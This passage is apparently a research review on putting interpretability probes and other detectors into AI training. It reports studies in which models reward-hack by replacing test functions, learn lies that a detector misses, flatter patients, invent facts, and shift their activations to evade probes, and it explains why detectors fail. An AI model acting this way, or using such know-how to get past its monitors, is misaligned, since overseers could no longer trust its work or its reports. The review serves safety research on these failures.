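Byrnes corrected the original argument on 13 February 2026. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, and only one of them sets off the detector. Learning beliefs doesn't push the system towards the undetected plan, and wouldn't create that plan if it didn't exist. But if the system happens to carry it out, the reward will make the system more likely to do so again. A plan that only partly escapes the detector may also earn a somewhat better reward, and the system could then improve on it step by step. This is ordinary selection pressure, the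 first term of the full gradient, and separating beliefs from desires doesn't remove it.

Byrnes still considers this design much less obviously doomed than the language-model version, because the reward can't directly change the beliefs to allow an undetectable plan. Compassion is only modest encouragement, though, since Byrnes points out that human social instincts look robustly kind in theory but often aren't in practice.

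### Scoring the text with a frozen copy

A developer can partly achieve this separation in a language model by keeping a frozen copy of the starting model. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Those activations depend only on the text of the answer and the copy's fixed weights, so the second term of the full gradient is zero.

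The copy also protects the score from accidental changes in how the trained model represents things. The rotated model from earlier would write the same answers as before, so the copy would give them the same scores.

Optimisation pressure can still act through the text. If a dishonest answer happens to produce innocent-looking activations in the copy, it keeps its reward, and training makes similar answers more likely. Freezing the copy may even make this easier, because wording that avoids detection once will avoid it for the rest of training.

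*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) took precautions against both routes. It reports the Goodfire experiments that Mowshowitz thought had applied too little pressure. When a probe flagged a factual claim as doubtful, Gemma-3-12B-IT had to maintain, retract or correct it. The frozen copy then processed the response, and a second probe estimated the chance that the response had dealt with the error. The researchers multiplied this estimate by scores for legibility and staying on topic, so that gibberish that did well on the probe would receive almost no reward.

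These extra checks make it harder for the model to evade the probe through the text it writes, but they don't rule it out. Both checks come from the frozen copy, and a false correction could pass them if it were fluent and relevant. Prasad and colleagues report that the precautions worked over 360 training steps because correcting errors was easier to learn than evading the probe, but they accept that more optimisation might change this.

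A frozen copy has another weakness if the probe is meant to detect lying. Whether a statement is a lie depends partly on what the speaker believes. If the trained model has learned something the copy doesn't know, the trained model can state the opposite, and the copy may process that statement without any sign that it is false. This could happen more often as training takes the model further from its starting point.

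### Would selection defeat more detectors?

So far the comparison has favoured putting the probe in the reward, but one reply to Nanda's post reaches the opposite conclusion. The commenter guesses that, with the probe in the reward, a model would still learn quite quickly to keep its thinking from triggering it, and that this would be worse than direct evasion because it would generalise to more probes. The commenter thinks backpropagating through one probe would most likely teach the model to evade only that probe.

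Direct evasion may be narrow, lowering one probe's score while barely changing another's. Let v and u be the directions of two linear probes for the same concept, each of length 1. If training moves the activations a distance δ in the direction opposite to v, the first score falls by δ and the second by δ(u · v). Two useful probes can point in quite different directions, as Wehner and Fritz found when they fitted toxicity probes to separate samples. If u · v = 0.1, a move that lowers the first score by 5 lowers the second by only 0.5.

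Selection can't make that kind of targeted change. It lowers the score by changing what the model writes, which can affect every detector at once. If a model learns to present a cheat as a sensible engineering decision, a second probe reads activations from the same misleading explanation, and a language model or person checking the answer reads that explanation too. If selection instead finds honest answers, the improvement should also show up on every detector.

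Another reply in the thread cites reward models, which developers have used for years to score answers in training. Many are language models with a linear layer at the end, so they are much like a probe on the final activations, and using them does not seem to have badly harmed interpretability. This is somewhat reassuring, but a reward model usually has its own weights, so it is better evidence about frozen copies than about probes that read the model being trained.

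Nanda would prefer experiments to guesses here, and lists as an open question how much harder it is to break a probe when gradients don't pass through it. The answer affects which detector a developer should hold out. If direct evasion is as narrow as the commenter thinks, a second probe with a different direction could catch it. Evasion through the text requires a check that doesn't depend on how the answer reads, such as running the code on tests the model has never had access to.

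## The view that it depends on what the training task still rewards

If a model has no good way to do its task without the behaviour a detector flags, the detector can fail whether it is used in the reward or in the loss. Some researchers therefore think that where an intervention acts matters less than whether the model can still do the task well without the blocked trait.

Goodfire presented this view in its February 2026 essay as the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradient layer by layer). In the essay, Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, argues that many attempts to use a model's internals in training fail because they work against what the model learns from the data. The main example is his claim about gradient projection, described earlier.

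In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, McGrath explained why projection fails. The parts of a model that support pirate-speak are spread throughout it, so if a developer removes the pirate direction from the gradient halfway through the network, training can build the habit in later layers. His colleague Dan Balsam added that each new example pushes the model toward pirate-speak again. Their company, Goodfire, is building its own techniques into a commercial platform called Silico.

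Nanda, who doesn't work at Goodfire, quotes its phrase with approval but sets a less demanding test. He requires only that an intervention be harder to break than an acceptable alternative is to learn. Training can still break the intervention if the alternative is slow to find or improves the training objective less. Nanda expects interventions to work best when they influence how a model generalises from its data.

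Emergent misalignment is one such case. *Where do LLM values come from*, a 2026 post, describes it as broad misbehaviour arising from narrow training, for example on insecure code. A model can fit that data by becoming malicious in general, or by writing insecure code and otherwise staying the same. If the narrow solution fits just as well and is easy to learn, even a fairly weak block on general malice may be enough to prevent the broad misbehaviour.

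### Adding an acceptable feature

Case (c) of the two-route model had no acceptable alternative. With w₁ frozen at zero, the weak copy w₂ was the only way to reduce the error, so it eventually learned the whole function. Now add a feature z that the developer is happy for the model to use, and let z equal x in every training example:

f(x, z) = w₁·x + w₂·(0.3x) + w₃·z

With w₁ still at zero, the error is e = 0.3w₂ + w₃ − 1. The gradient is 0.3e for w₂ and e for w₃, so w₃ grows more than three times as fast as w₂. Training stops when the error reaches zero, at about w₃ = 0.92 and w₂ = 0.28. At that point z supplies 92% of the learned function and the weak copy supplies 8%. The leak shows only if x and z differ after training. For x = 1 and z = 0, the model outputs 0.08, whereas a model that had learned only the blocked route would output 1.

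The leak grows as z gets harder to learn. If z is 0.5x instead of x, the weak copy ends up supplying 26% of the function. At 0.3x, z and the copy each supply half, and at 0.1x the copy supplies 90%. Training still stops, because z and the copy together match the target.

It doesn't stop if z predicts the target imperfectly. Suppose z is as large as x on average, but its correlation with x, written ρ, is below 1. No weight on z can then bring the error to zero, but a large enough weight on the copy can. Once z has contributed what it can, the copy continues to grow at a rate roughly proportional to 0.09 × (1 − ρ²), until it has replaced z completely. With the same step size of 0.1 as before, the copy supplies this much of the blocked function:

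| Correlation of z with the target | After 50 steps | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 15% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 58% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 96% | over 99% |

At a correlation of 0.99, a developer who checked after 50 steps could hardly tell the leak from the one with a perfect feature.

Solving problems honestly was an imperfect alternative for the coding model because its honest attempts often failed the tests, while an answer that replaced the tests could pass every time. If this view is right, the same intervention should last longer on problems that the model can usually solve honestly.

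### Changing what training aims at

"Fighting backprop" is a loose phrase, but Bhalla and colleagues, most of whose work here also comes from Goodfire, use a standard formula that makes it more precise. Developers often maximise a reward minus a KL penalty, which charges the model for giving outputs different probabilities from those of its starting model. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is then:

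π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the starting model uses emoji in 20% of its answers, the reward gives 2 extra points for emoji, and β = 1. If emoji use is unrelated to the rest of the reward, the formula multiplies the odds of using emoji by e², or about 7.4, so the best model uses them in 65% of its answers. Gradient projection leaves the target at 65% and only makes it harder to reach, while subtracting the 2 points moves the target back to 20%.

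Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" a trait, and they treat data filtering, inoculation prompts and some kinds of steering as other ways to do it.

In practice, developers change the reward by subtracting a detector's score, which measures the trait imperfectly. Suppose the detector always misses the same tenth of emoji answers, so those answers keep their 2 points. The best model then uses emoji in 29% of its answers, and the detector misses 45% of these emoji answers instead of 10%. So the detector's quality still matters on this view.

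The principle also covers two different problems, since the pressure against an intervention can come from the task or from the penalty itself. McGrath gives backpropagating through a probe as another example of fighting gradient descent, but the task may not reward the trait in that case. If the model already has the trait, the penalty can still push training to re-encode it, as in the rotation example. Giving the model an acceptable alternative reduces the pressure from the task, but training may still disguise the trait instead of removing it if disguising it is easier.

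### Removing the examples that teach the trait

If the trouble comes from what the data reward, the developer can change the data. Removing every example that teaches a trait leaves no gradient towards it, as in case (d), so there is no pressure to counteract. The classifier that picks the examples can make mistakes, but the developer runs it once on a fixed dataset, so training can't produce new examples that exploit those mistakes. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because the model writes new examples throughout training.

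However, developers can only target lessons they know about. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a June 2026 account of work by Bhalla and colleagues, gives several examples from Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. Each pair contains a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Dolci's makers wanted to produce good models, but some pairs preferred answers that complied with harmful requests presented as fiction. Other pairs taught models to offer links on sensitive subjects, and nearly all the links the trained model produced were invented.

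In one group of pairs, the chosen answers were vivid fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behaviour nobody would think to test for, while the rejected answers politely declined. Training on Dolci also taught a model to praise users for nonsensical physics questions, although general tests of flattery showed little change. Groups of examples tied to particular prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

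Developers also cannot always find such lessons by reading the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that language models can acquire unintended biases from apparently harmless data with no explicit cues. *Where do LLM values come from* makes a similar point about datasets meant to teach only good traits, and notes that developers often discover the changes after training.

Goodfire's answer is to predict the lessons before training. Bhalla and colleagues ran Dolci through a model and compared the features active on preferred and rejected answers. For concepts across the whole dataset, their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different features changed during training. For lessons tied to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%. The method was therefore less reliable for the narrow lessons that a developer is least likely to think of.

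Dolci was built for the Olmo models, which are developed by the institute Ai2. Ai2 points out that an open training pipeline lets researchers test which data caused a change. But a developer who adapts someone else's model may not have access to the earlier data.

Identifying a lesson is also easier than removing it. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the fan-fiction examples, the model still learned some of the habit, probably from related data. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (April 2026), removing the 30,000 most suspect of 378,000 pairs cut one kind of harmful compliance by 63%.

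These failures are a serious practical problem for filtering, but they differ from evasion because neither creates optimisation pressure to hide anything from the filter. A lesson missing from the filter's list would have been in the data anyway, and related examples that get past the filter exert ordinary task pressure.

### Choosing among the parts of a gradient

Goodfire's more ambitious proposal is to keep the examples and choose what the model learns from each one. Its essay labelled the parts of a gradient with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features to which researchers can give names. Let aᵢ be the activity of feature i at a token, dᵢ its direction and g the gradient with respect to the activations there. The feature's score is:

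average over tokens of aᵢ · (dᵢ · g)

The company separated pirate-speak from mathematics this way. McGrath imagines a language model that applies a written set of principles to such scores for every example and chooses which changes to keep. It might keep the mathematics and discard the pirate-speak, or even use the example to steer the model being trained away from pirate-speak.

Longterm Wiki summarises an objection to this from the forum LessWrong, which is that harmful behaviour may develop through uninterpreted parts of the gradient because selection pressure can exploit them. On this argument, choosing among labelled parts helps only if the developer can identify all the relevant parts and interpret them correctly, which nobody can do at present. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) reports a method that splits training gradients into components without specifying in advance what to look for, but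 it claims interpretable results only for the most coherent components.

In the extended example, suppose the developer has a label for w₁ but none for w₂. Deleting the labelled part of every update is the same as freezing w₁, so the objection is right that learning can continue through w₂. But the developer needs to know less than the objection implies. If z predicts the target perfectly, the unlabelled copy supplies only 8% of the function, even though the developer doesn't know it exists. If z is imperfect or missing, the copy eventually takes over. Labelling more routes would slow this down, but a large model may have too many to label.

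Goodfire accepts that simple deletion fails. Balsam told the podcast's host that the aim was to reshape the loss so that the gradient no longer points towards the unwanted behaviour, correcting the host's description of the method as blocking unwanted updates. The public examples he and McGrath gave were inoculation prompting and steering towards a trait during training. McGrath considers a fixed prompt only a partial solution because the developer applies it to every example, even where it is irrelevant. Bhalla and colleagues found that one version of steering also created optimisation pressure against itself.

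McGrath proposes keeping some detectors out of training by using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, while the model trains and saving slower, more expressive ones for the final test. He calls this solution hypothetical and concedes that the two kinds of tool may share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which would limit the test's independence. In *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread about the company, he wrote that he would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only after finding a strong solution to this problem.

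The published evidence covers only part of what Goodfire claims. Its essay announced, as an example of its approach, the hallucination work that Prasad and colleagues published the same month. They report 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false statements. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The experiment used a probe on a frozen copy of the model as a reward and did not select among parts of a gradient.

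Bhalla and colleagues provide direct evidence for changing what the data or reward teaches, although their formula assumes that the targeted trait is independent of everything else the reward favours. When they targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds often declined too. They also tried to suppress four of the narrow behaviours in Dolci, but even with the best intervention for each, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. Goodfire acknowledges in its summary that its interventions didn't fully remove the invented links or the flattery about physics.

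The essay states that suitable algorithms exist for choosing among parts of a gradient but doesn't describe one. Goodfire's list of research in June 2026 included no title on the subject, so at that point the claim rested on the company's word. McGrath said on the podcast that Goodfire was holding some work back for commercial reasons and because a company would find it hard to reverse course after publishing most of a dangerous technique.

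## Does penalising detected cheating produce honest models?

The Qwen3-4B coding task is a good test of these views because a program can count the model's real cheats whether or not a detector flags them. In *Steering RL Training*, the prompt named the function that would run the tests but didn't mention that an answer could replace it. An answer counted as a cheat only if it passed the model's own version of the tests and failed the real ones. After 200 training steps with no intervention, the model cheated on 79% of the evaluation problems. It also replaced the test function on another 14% that it solved, so about 93% of its answers replaced the function.

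The researchers then compared penalties with screening (dropping flagged answers), using several detectors and three training runs for each combination. The penalty was 3.0, equal to the reward for passing the tests. With a perfect detector, both methods kept cheating below 1%. In both cases the model also became better at coding than one trained without the loophole, which the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't explain.

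Imperfect detectors gave more mixed results. When the researchers reversed 10% of the perfect detector's verdicts at random, the penalty left an average of 15% cheating. Most runs in the study ended either with almost no cheating or with 40–60%, and this average comes from one failed run and two clean ones. A penalty based on a probe did better, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. Cheating ended at 0%, and no run produced more than three cheats among its roughly 51,000 answers. The researchers suggest that the probe may have picked up early signs of cheating. But with only three runs for each detector, no failures against one is weak evidence that the probe was better.

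Screening failed more often than penalising. Across all detectors, four screening runs ended with more than 20% cheating, compared with one penalty run. One detector, a language model used as a judge, was right only about half the time during training, mostly because it flagged so many innocent answers, but it caught 85–95% of the cheats. Penalising the answers it flagged still gave some protection, whereas two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in reward hacking.

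Later versions of this work came to different conclusions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a version for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that the best interventions matched a model trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in cheating. But Wong and colleagues trained for twice as long, and most of their penalty runs failed.

Differences between the probes probably explain much of this gap. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of cheating on held-out problems from the same dataset. The standard probe in the later paper was trained on general examples of deception, and at its chosen threshold it caught only 51% of cheats on the coding task. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheats from three earlier runs and repeated those runs with it, none of the repeats ended in reward hacking. The early success therefore seems to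 have depended on knowing in advance what the cheating would look like.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the failed run with the 90% detector, the penalty was too small. Cheating still earned an average reward of 0.8 after penalties, while an honest answer that failed the tests earned 0.5, so the model did better by cheating on problems it couldn't solve. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4.0 would have made cheating the worse option, because a caught cheat would earn −0.5 and cheating would average −0.10, but they didn't test this.

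The same calculation works for any detector whose errors are random. Let C be the reward for passing the tests, P the penalty and m the miss rate, meaning the share of cheats that the detector fails to flag. Compared with an honest failure, a cheat gains C and loses P whenever the detector catches it. On average it gains C − (1 − m)P, which is negative only if:

P > C / (1 − m)

With C = 3 and m = 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 3.33. This assumes that the detector never flags honest answers. If it flags a share q of them, an honest attempt loses qP on average, and if honest attempts succeed with probability s, they also gain sC. Cheating then earns less than trying honestly only if:

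P(1 − m − q) > C(1 − s)

The table gives the smallest penalty that meets these conditions when passing the tests earns 3.0.

| Error rate | Cheating earns less than honest failure, no false alarms | Cheating earns less than honest failure, false alarms as common as misses | Cheating earns less than honest attempts that succeed 35% of the time, same false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.95 |
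| 10% | 3.3 | 3.75 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 6.0 | no penalty is enough | no penalty is enough |

Because of the second condition, a penalty of 3.0 can look adequate on average and still fail. Wong and colleagues' average rewards of 0.8 for cheating and 1.25 for honest attempts assume a success rate of 35%. But the optimiser compares answers to the same problem, and problems differ in difficulty. With 10% misses and 10% false alarms, a penalty of 3.0 favours honest work only on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time. The model's average success rate on the training problems was about 20% at the start, so cheating would presumably have earned more reward than honest work on many of them.

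The formula also suggests that the general deception probe could have failed without any evasion. It caught 51% of cheats and flagged about 10% of honest answers. Even if those errors had been random, cheating would have averaged 1.97 and honest attempts 1.26. This fits Wong and colleagues' observation that cheating first spread in cases the probe missed from the start. The model changed how it represented cheating only later.

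Raising the penalty also lowers the reward for honest answers that the detector wrongly flags. With a penalty of 3.0, a correct answer flagged this way receives 0.5, the same as a failure. With a penalty of 4.0, it receives −0.5, so training favours a wrong answer over a correct one. In the 2025 study, less accurate detectors were associated with worse coding performance. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties.

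Wong and colleagues tested penalties of half, one and two times the reward for passing. The small penalties didn't reduce reward hacking, and the model learned to cheat without first learning to evade the detector. With a penalty of 1.5, a caught cheat still earned 2.0, more than an average honest attempt, so even a perfect detector would have failed to discourage cheating.

At the other extreme was a penalty of up to 6.0 that rose in proportion to the probe's score. In 40% of these runs, the model collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Almost every answer was penalised, and the average penalty was close to the whole reward for solving a problem, so a low probe score was worth about as much as a correct solution. Across the experiments, stronger detector signals were correlated with less reward hacking but more evasion of probes, though the second correlation was fairly weak (−0.24, compared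 with −0.65 for the first).

Larger penalties can also reduce cheating outside the training task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever it detected cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested the model on programming problems unlike those in training. As the penalty grew, cheating fell from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

### Dropping cheats instead of penalising them

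When Wong and colleagues repeated the 2025 study's screening test, cheating took over in four of ten runs. Detector errors can't explain this, because no cheat contributed to the reward signal in any of those runs. The original study, using a perfect detector, had found 0.9% cheating with screening and 0% with penalties, a gap that looked too small to matter.

As in the 2025 study, answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem stayed in training, and screening raises the average reward for replacing the function. Suppose the model solves 35% of problems whether or not it replaces the function, and that a replaced test always passes. Answers that leave the function alone earn an average reward of 1.55. Among answers that replace it, screening drops the 65% that don't solve the problem, because those are cheats. The rest all earn 3.5, so in the remaining data replacing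 the function has a higher average reward than leaving it alone, even though replacing it doesn't help the model solve the problem.

A penalty of 3.0 removes this bias. The cheats stay in the comparison with a reward of 0.5, and the average for replacing the function falls to 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.55, the same as for leaving it alone. In the real experiment some replaced tests failed, which would have reduced the bias under screening. Still, there is good reason to doubt that dropping bad examples is always the gentler choice, because when the examples come from the model itself, dropping its failures changes which habits seem to succeed.

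One remedy is to flag every attempt at cheating, including failed and unnecessary ones. Jiang and colleagues found that whether this works depends heavily on how the developer labels the detector's training data. They collected 173,561 records of a coding agent's work and measured how often a detector gave an attempted cheat a higher suspicion score than an honest answer to the same problem. Where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheats did so 13–65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so some of these detectors scored attempts lower than honest answers more often than not. Detectors trained on all attempts scored the attempt higher 96–99.8% of the time.

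Wong and colleagues now recommend screening when the detector is a probe, provided the threshold is low enough to catch most attempts to cheat. This recommendation partly reverses the 2025 result. Their reason is that penalties taught the model to change the activations the probe reads, while screening did not. Some screened runs still ended in reward hacking of kinds the probe already missed, and screening brought no benefit when the detector was a language model reading the answers.

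A developer can also remove cheats before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* filtered them out of the supervised fine-tuning data, and cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Filtering needs a perfect labeller, but only once and for a fixed set of examples. Filtering and penalties both preserved the model's real performance better than inoculation prompting did.

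Starting with a model that has no habit of cheating may not work everywhere. Qwen3-4B almost never cheated before training, but it still found the loophole every time. This approach helps most when the model is unlikely to find the cheat by itself.

### Lies that pay if the detector misses them

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that misses are random. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what happens when a model can learn which lies a detector misses. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

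The researchers used 5% of the examples to fit a probe that detects lies, then applied it to most of the rest. Simulated labellers preferred a lie to the truth unless the probe flagged the lie. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The best strategy was therefore to lie without being detected, and the experiment tested whether training would produce this strategy.

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these preferences with two methods. The first was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the coding studies also used. It is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own current answers, which in this case were scored by a reward model trained on the labellers' preferences. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is off-policy because the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset.

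The results depended on the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it catches. Under GRPO, a model ended up lying in 8% of its answers when trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. The change was abrupt, occurring at about 70–75% sensitivity in the main results, but nearer 60% according to an appendix. Below that point, more than 85% of answers were lies, and nearly all of them escaped the detector used in training.

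Under DPO, lying rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detector sensitivity. The original model already lied in about 22% of its answers, which suggests that DPO taught it little extra lying rather than honesty. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the model couldn't easily learn to fool the detector because it saw only one pair of answers to each question.

The rewards show how much the GRPO models gained by finding the right lies. If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie averages:

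2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever t is above a third. With the detector that caught 57% of lies, a lie chosen at random would have earned 0.29 on average, so a model that couldn't tell lies apart should have become honest. For lying to earn more than honesty, training had to concentrate on lies that the detector missed more than two-thirds of the time. The penalty formula therefore needs the miss rate for the cheats a model will eventually produce, which a developer can't measure before training.

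No gradient passed through the detector here. It ran on a fixed set of answers before the main training began, and its results affected the model only through the labellers' preferences. This counts against the idea that keeping a detector out of the loss is enough to prevent evasion. DPO had no gradient through the detector either, so a gradient can't explain the gap between the two methods. The gap most plausibly comes from whether the model could try its own answers and receive scores for them.

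The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave think this is because the labelled data then contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common.

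If so, a better reward model should make matters worse, and it did. With a reward model trained directly on the true reward values, the language model needed a more sensitive detector before it became honest. It lied about 90% of the time with a detector that caught 70% of lies, and about 25% of the time with one that caught 88%. A developer who upgrades the reward model without improving the detector could therefore make a safe arrangement unsafe.

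A more sensitive detector can also increase lying. In the main experiments, a careful labeller checked every flagged answer, so truthful answers were never penalised for false alarms. A cheaper version marked down every flagged answer without checking it. This worked about as well at 80–90% sensitivity, but lying rose again above 90%, where false alarms became common. The result is preliminary and depends heavily on one badly behaved model. Lying may have risen because penalising truthful answers that set off the detector gives the reward model extra information about what the detector responds to.

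Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a further detector held out of training. Developers may find off-policy training and a strong KL penalty unattractive. On-policy methods usually produce better models, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use ever weaker KL penalties. Their experiment used one dataset, simulated labellers and a model already trained to be honest, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other systems.

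The setting was easier than coding in one respect, because the model could always give a truthful answer and receive a reward of 1. That option was not enough to prevent evasion when an undetected lie received twice the reward.

### When honest answers rarely earn a reward

In coding, honest work often earns almost no reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rewrite the tests for medium and hard programming problems. They used the same rewards as the Qwen3-4B study and, at first, no detector.

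From the first step, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but for about ten steps most of these attempts failed. Cheating then declined, and until about step 25 the models mainly tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded, and cheating came back in a form that worked and predominated for the rest of training. This pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. A developer who had looked only at step 20 might have concluded that training had stopped the cheating, although it had declined only because most attempts had failed.

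Wu and Tang suspected that cheating returned because honest answers earned so little reward. They first tested this with easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never returned to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. They then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10, which changed how much reward honest answers could earn without changing the problems. In both models, cheating returned sooner when the limit was lower. This is some of the most direct evidence for the view that the outcome depends on whether the task still rewards an acceptable alternative.

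Wong and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-4B. When they replaced hard problems with easier ones, raising the initial success rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in reward hacking fell from 100% to 60%. When hacking occurred, it began about 70 steps later on average. To check whether the easier problems only delayed cheating, they doubled the length of training on them, and the results hardly changed.

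Easier problems also reduce the penalty a developer needs. With 10% misses and 10% false alarms, the formula gives a minimum penalty of 3.0 when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and 1.9 when they succeed 49% of the time. However, developers usually train models on hard problems that the models can't yet solve, which limits how far they can use this remedy.

Wu and Tang then tried several penalties on the original problems. One came from a language model that judged whether an answer exploited the tests. The others used a "shortcut" score, which measures how far the model's activations lie along a direction associated with taking illegitimate shortcuts. These penalties either subtracted an amount based on the score from the reward or multiplied the reward by a factor that fell as the score rose. The table shows how often each model cheated after training.

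| Model | No penalty | Language-model judge | Subtracting the score | Multiplying by a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 64.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 47.8% | 15.1% |

Wu and Tang explain that multiplication reduces high rewards the most, and these go mainly to cheats. The size of the penalty offers a more specific explanation. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's score exceeds its group's average. Subtraction reduced the reward by 2z, so a successful cheat with z = 1 still earned 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. Multiplication used the factor 1 − ασ(z), where α sets the strength and σ(z) rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z increases from zero. At α = 1, the same cheat earned 0.94, still more than an honest failure. At α = 2, the factor is negative for every answer with an above-average score, so no penalised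 cheat could earn more than an honest failure. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%, and stronger penalties brought little further improvement.

Some cheating may have survived because the score is relative. If every answer in a group cheats, roughly half will score below average and escape the penalty. The models also stayed a little worse at honest coding. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems after training with the multiplied penalty, compared with 15.2% after training where it could not rewrite the tests and 1.2% after training where it could rewrite them without a penalty.

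### Flattery and invented facts

Replacing a test function is an unusually clear kind of cheating, so Wong and colleagues also tried their methods on two tasks where cheating is harder to define. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered medical questions from patients who suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The reward was 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. The model learned to agree with patients even though correct answers received a higher reward.

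A simple probe penalty had no effect on flattery. The researchers then lowered the probe's threshold, used easier questions and replaced the penalty with screening. Together these changes reduced flattery by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without a reward for flattery, while medical accuracy fell by about one point. A language-model judge did equally well after similar changes, with no loss of accuracy.

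In the second task, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward gave double weight to the number of facts. The model learned to invent facts. The best judge reduced this by 86 percentage points, mainly because of a lower threshold and a more capable judging model. The best probe reduced it by only 9 points, and screening and easier examples seemed to make the probe's results slightly worse. In the summary of an earlier version, for the 2026 ICML conference, Wong and colleagues said that better designs cut reward hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November paper claims such success only for some interventions, and adds that none of them fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance.

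The biography probe detected 68% of the invented facts in its training data, but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged once Qwen3-4B began training against the probe.

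## Does a detector still work after a model has been trained on it?

The biography probe's drop from 68% to 30% may have happened because the facts the model invented during training differed from those in the probe's own training data, or because training changed the activations that the probe reads. Usually a developer sees only that a detector has started flagging fewer answers, which could also mean that the model has stopped misbehaving.

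### Telling the causes apart

A detector's scores can fall because the model behaves better, because it writes bad answers that the detector misses, or because the way it internally encodes a concept changes during training, which is called representation drift. Drift affects only detectors that read the activations of the model being trained, not a language model that judges the text or a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model.

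To measure drift, the developer has the original model and the trained model read the same answers. Let s(M, y) be the probe's average score when model M reads the answers y. The original model M₀ wrote the answers y₀, and the trained model M₁ wrote y₁. The total change in score is then:

s(M₁, y₁) − s(M₀, y₀) = [s(M₀, y₁) − s(M₀, y₀)] + [s(M₁, y₁) − s(M₀, y₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new text and the second is drift. Suppose the average score falls from 0.60 to 0.15, and the new answers score 0.40 when the original model processes them. The text accounts for 0.20 of the fall and drift for the other 0.25. The developer still has to check the answers another way, such as running the code on hidden tests, to find out whether the 0.20 comes from fewer cheats or from cheats that look innocent.

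Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe scores the good example higher more often than not.

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks cheats above honest answers, so it can stay high even when the probe misses most cheats. Suppose cheats score 2 on average and honest answers score −2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the probe flags everything above 0. It catches 98% of cheats and its AUC is 0.998. If training lowers every score by 4, the AUC stays at 0.998, but the probe now catches only 2% of cheats. Moving the threshold to −4 restores the original performance. If training has rotated the direction that encodes cheating, the developer has to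 fit a new probe. If the model no longer encodes the difference in a form that a simple probe can read, a new simple probe will fail too.

### Drift when nobody trains on the probe

Probes can stop working even if they have no influence on training. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim et al., 2026) showed this, according to a July 2026 review of research on using model internals in training. The models in the study wrote Python functions and had access to the test case that would score the result. A penalty for long answers meant that hardcoding the expected output earned more reward than solving the problem.

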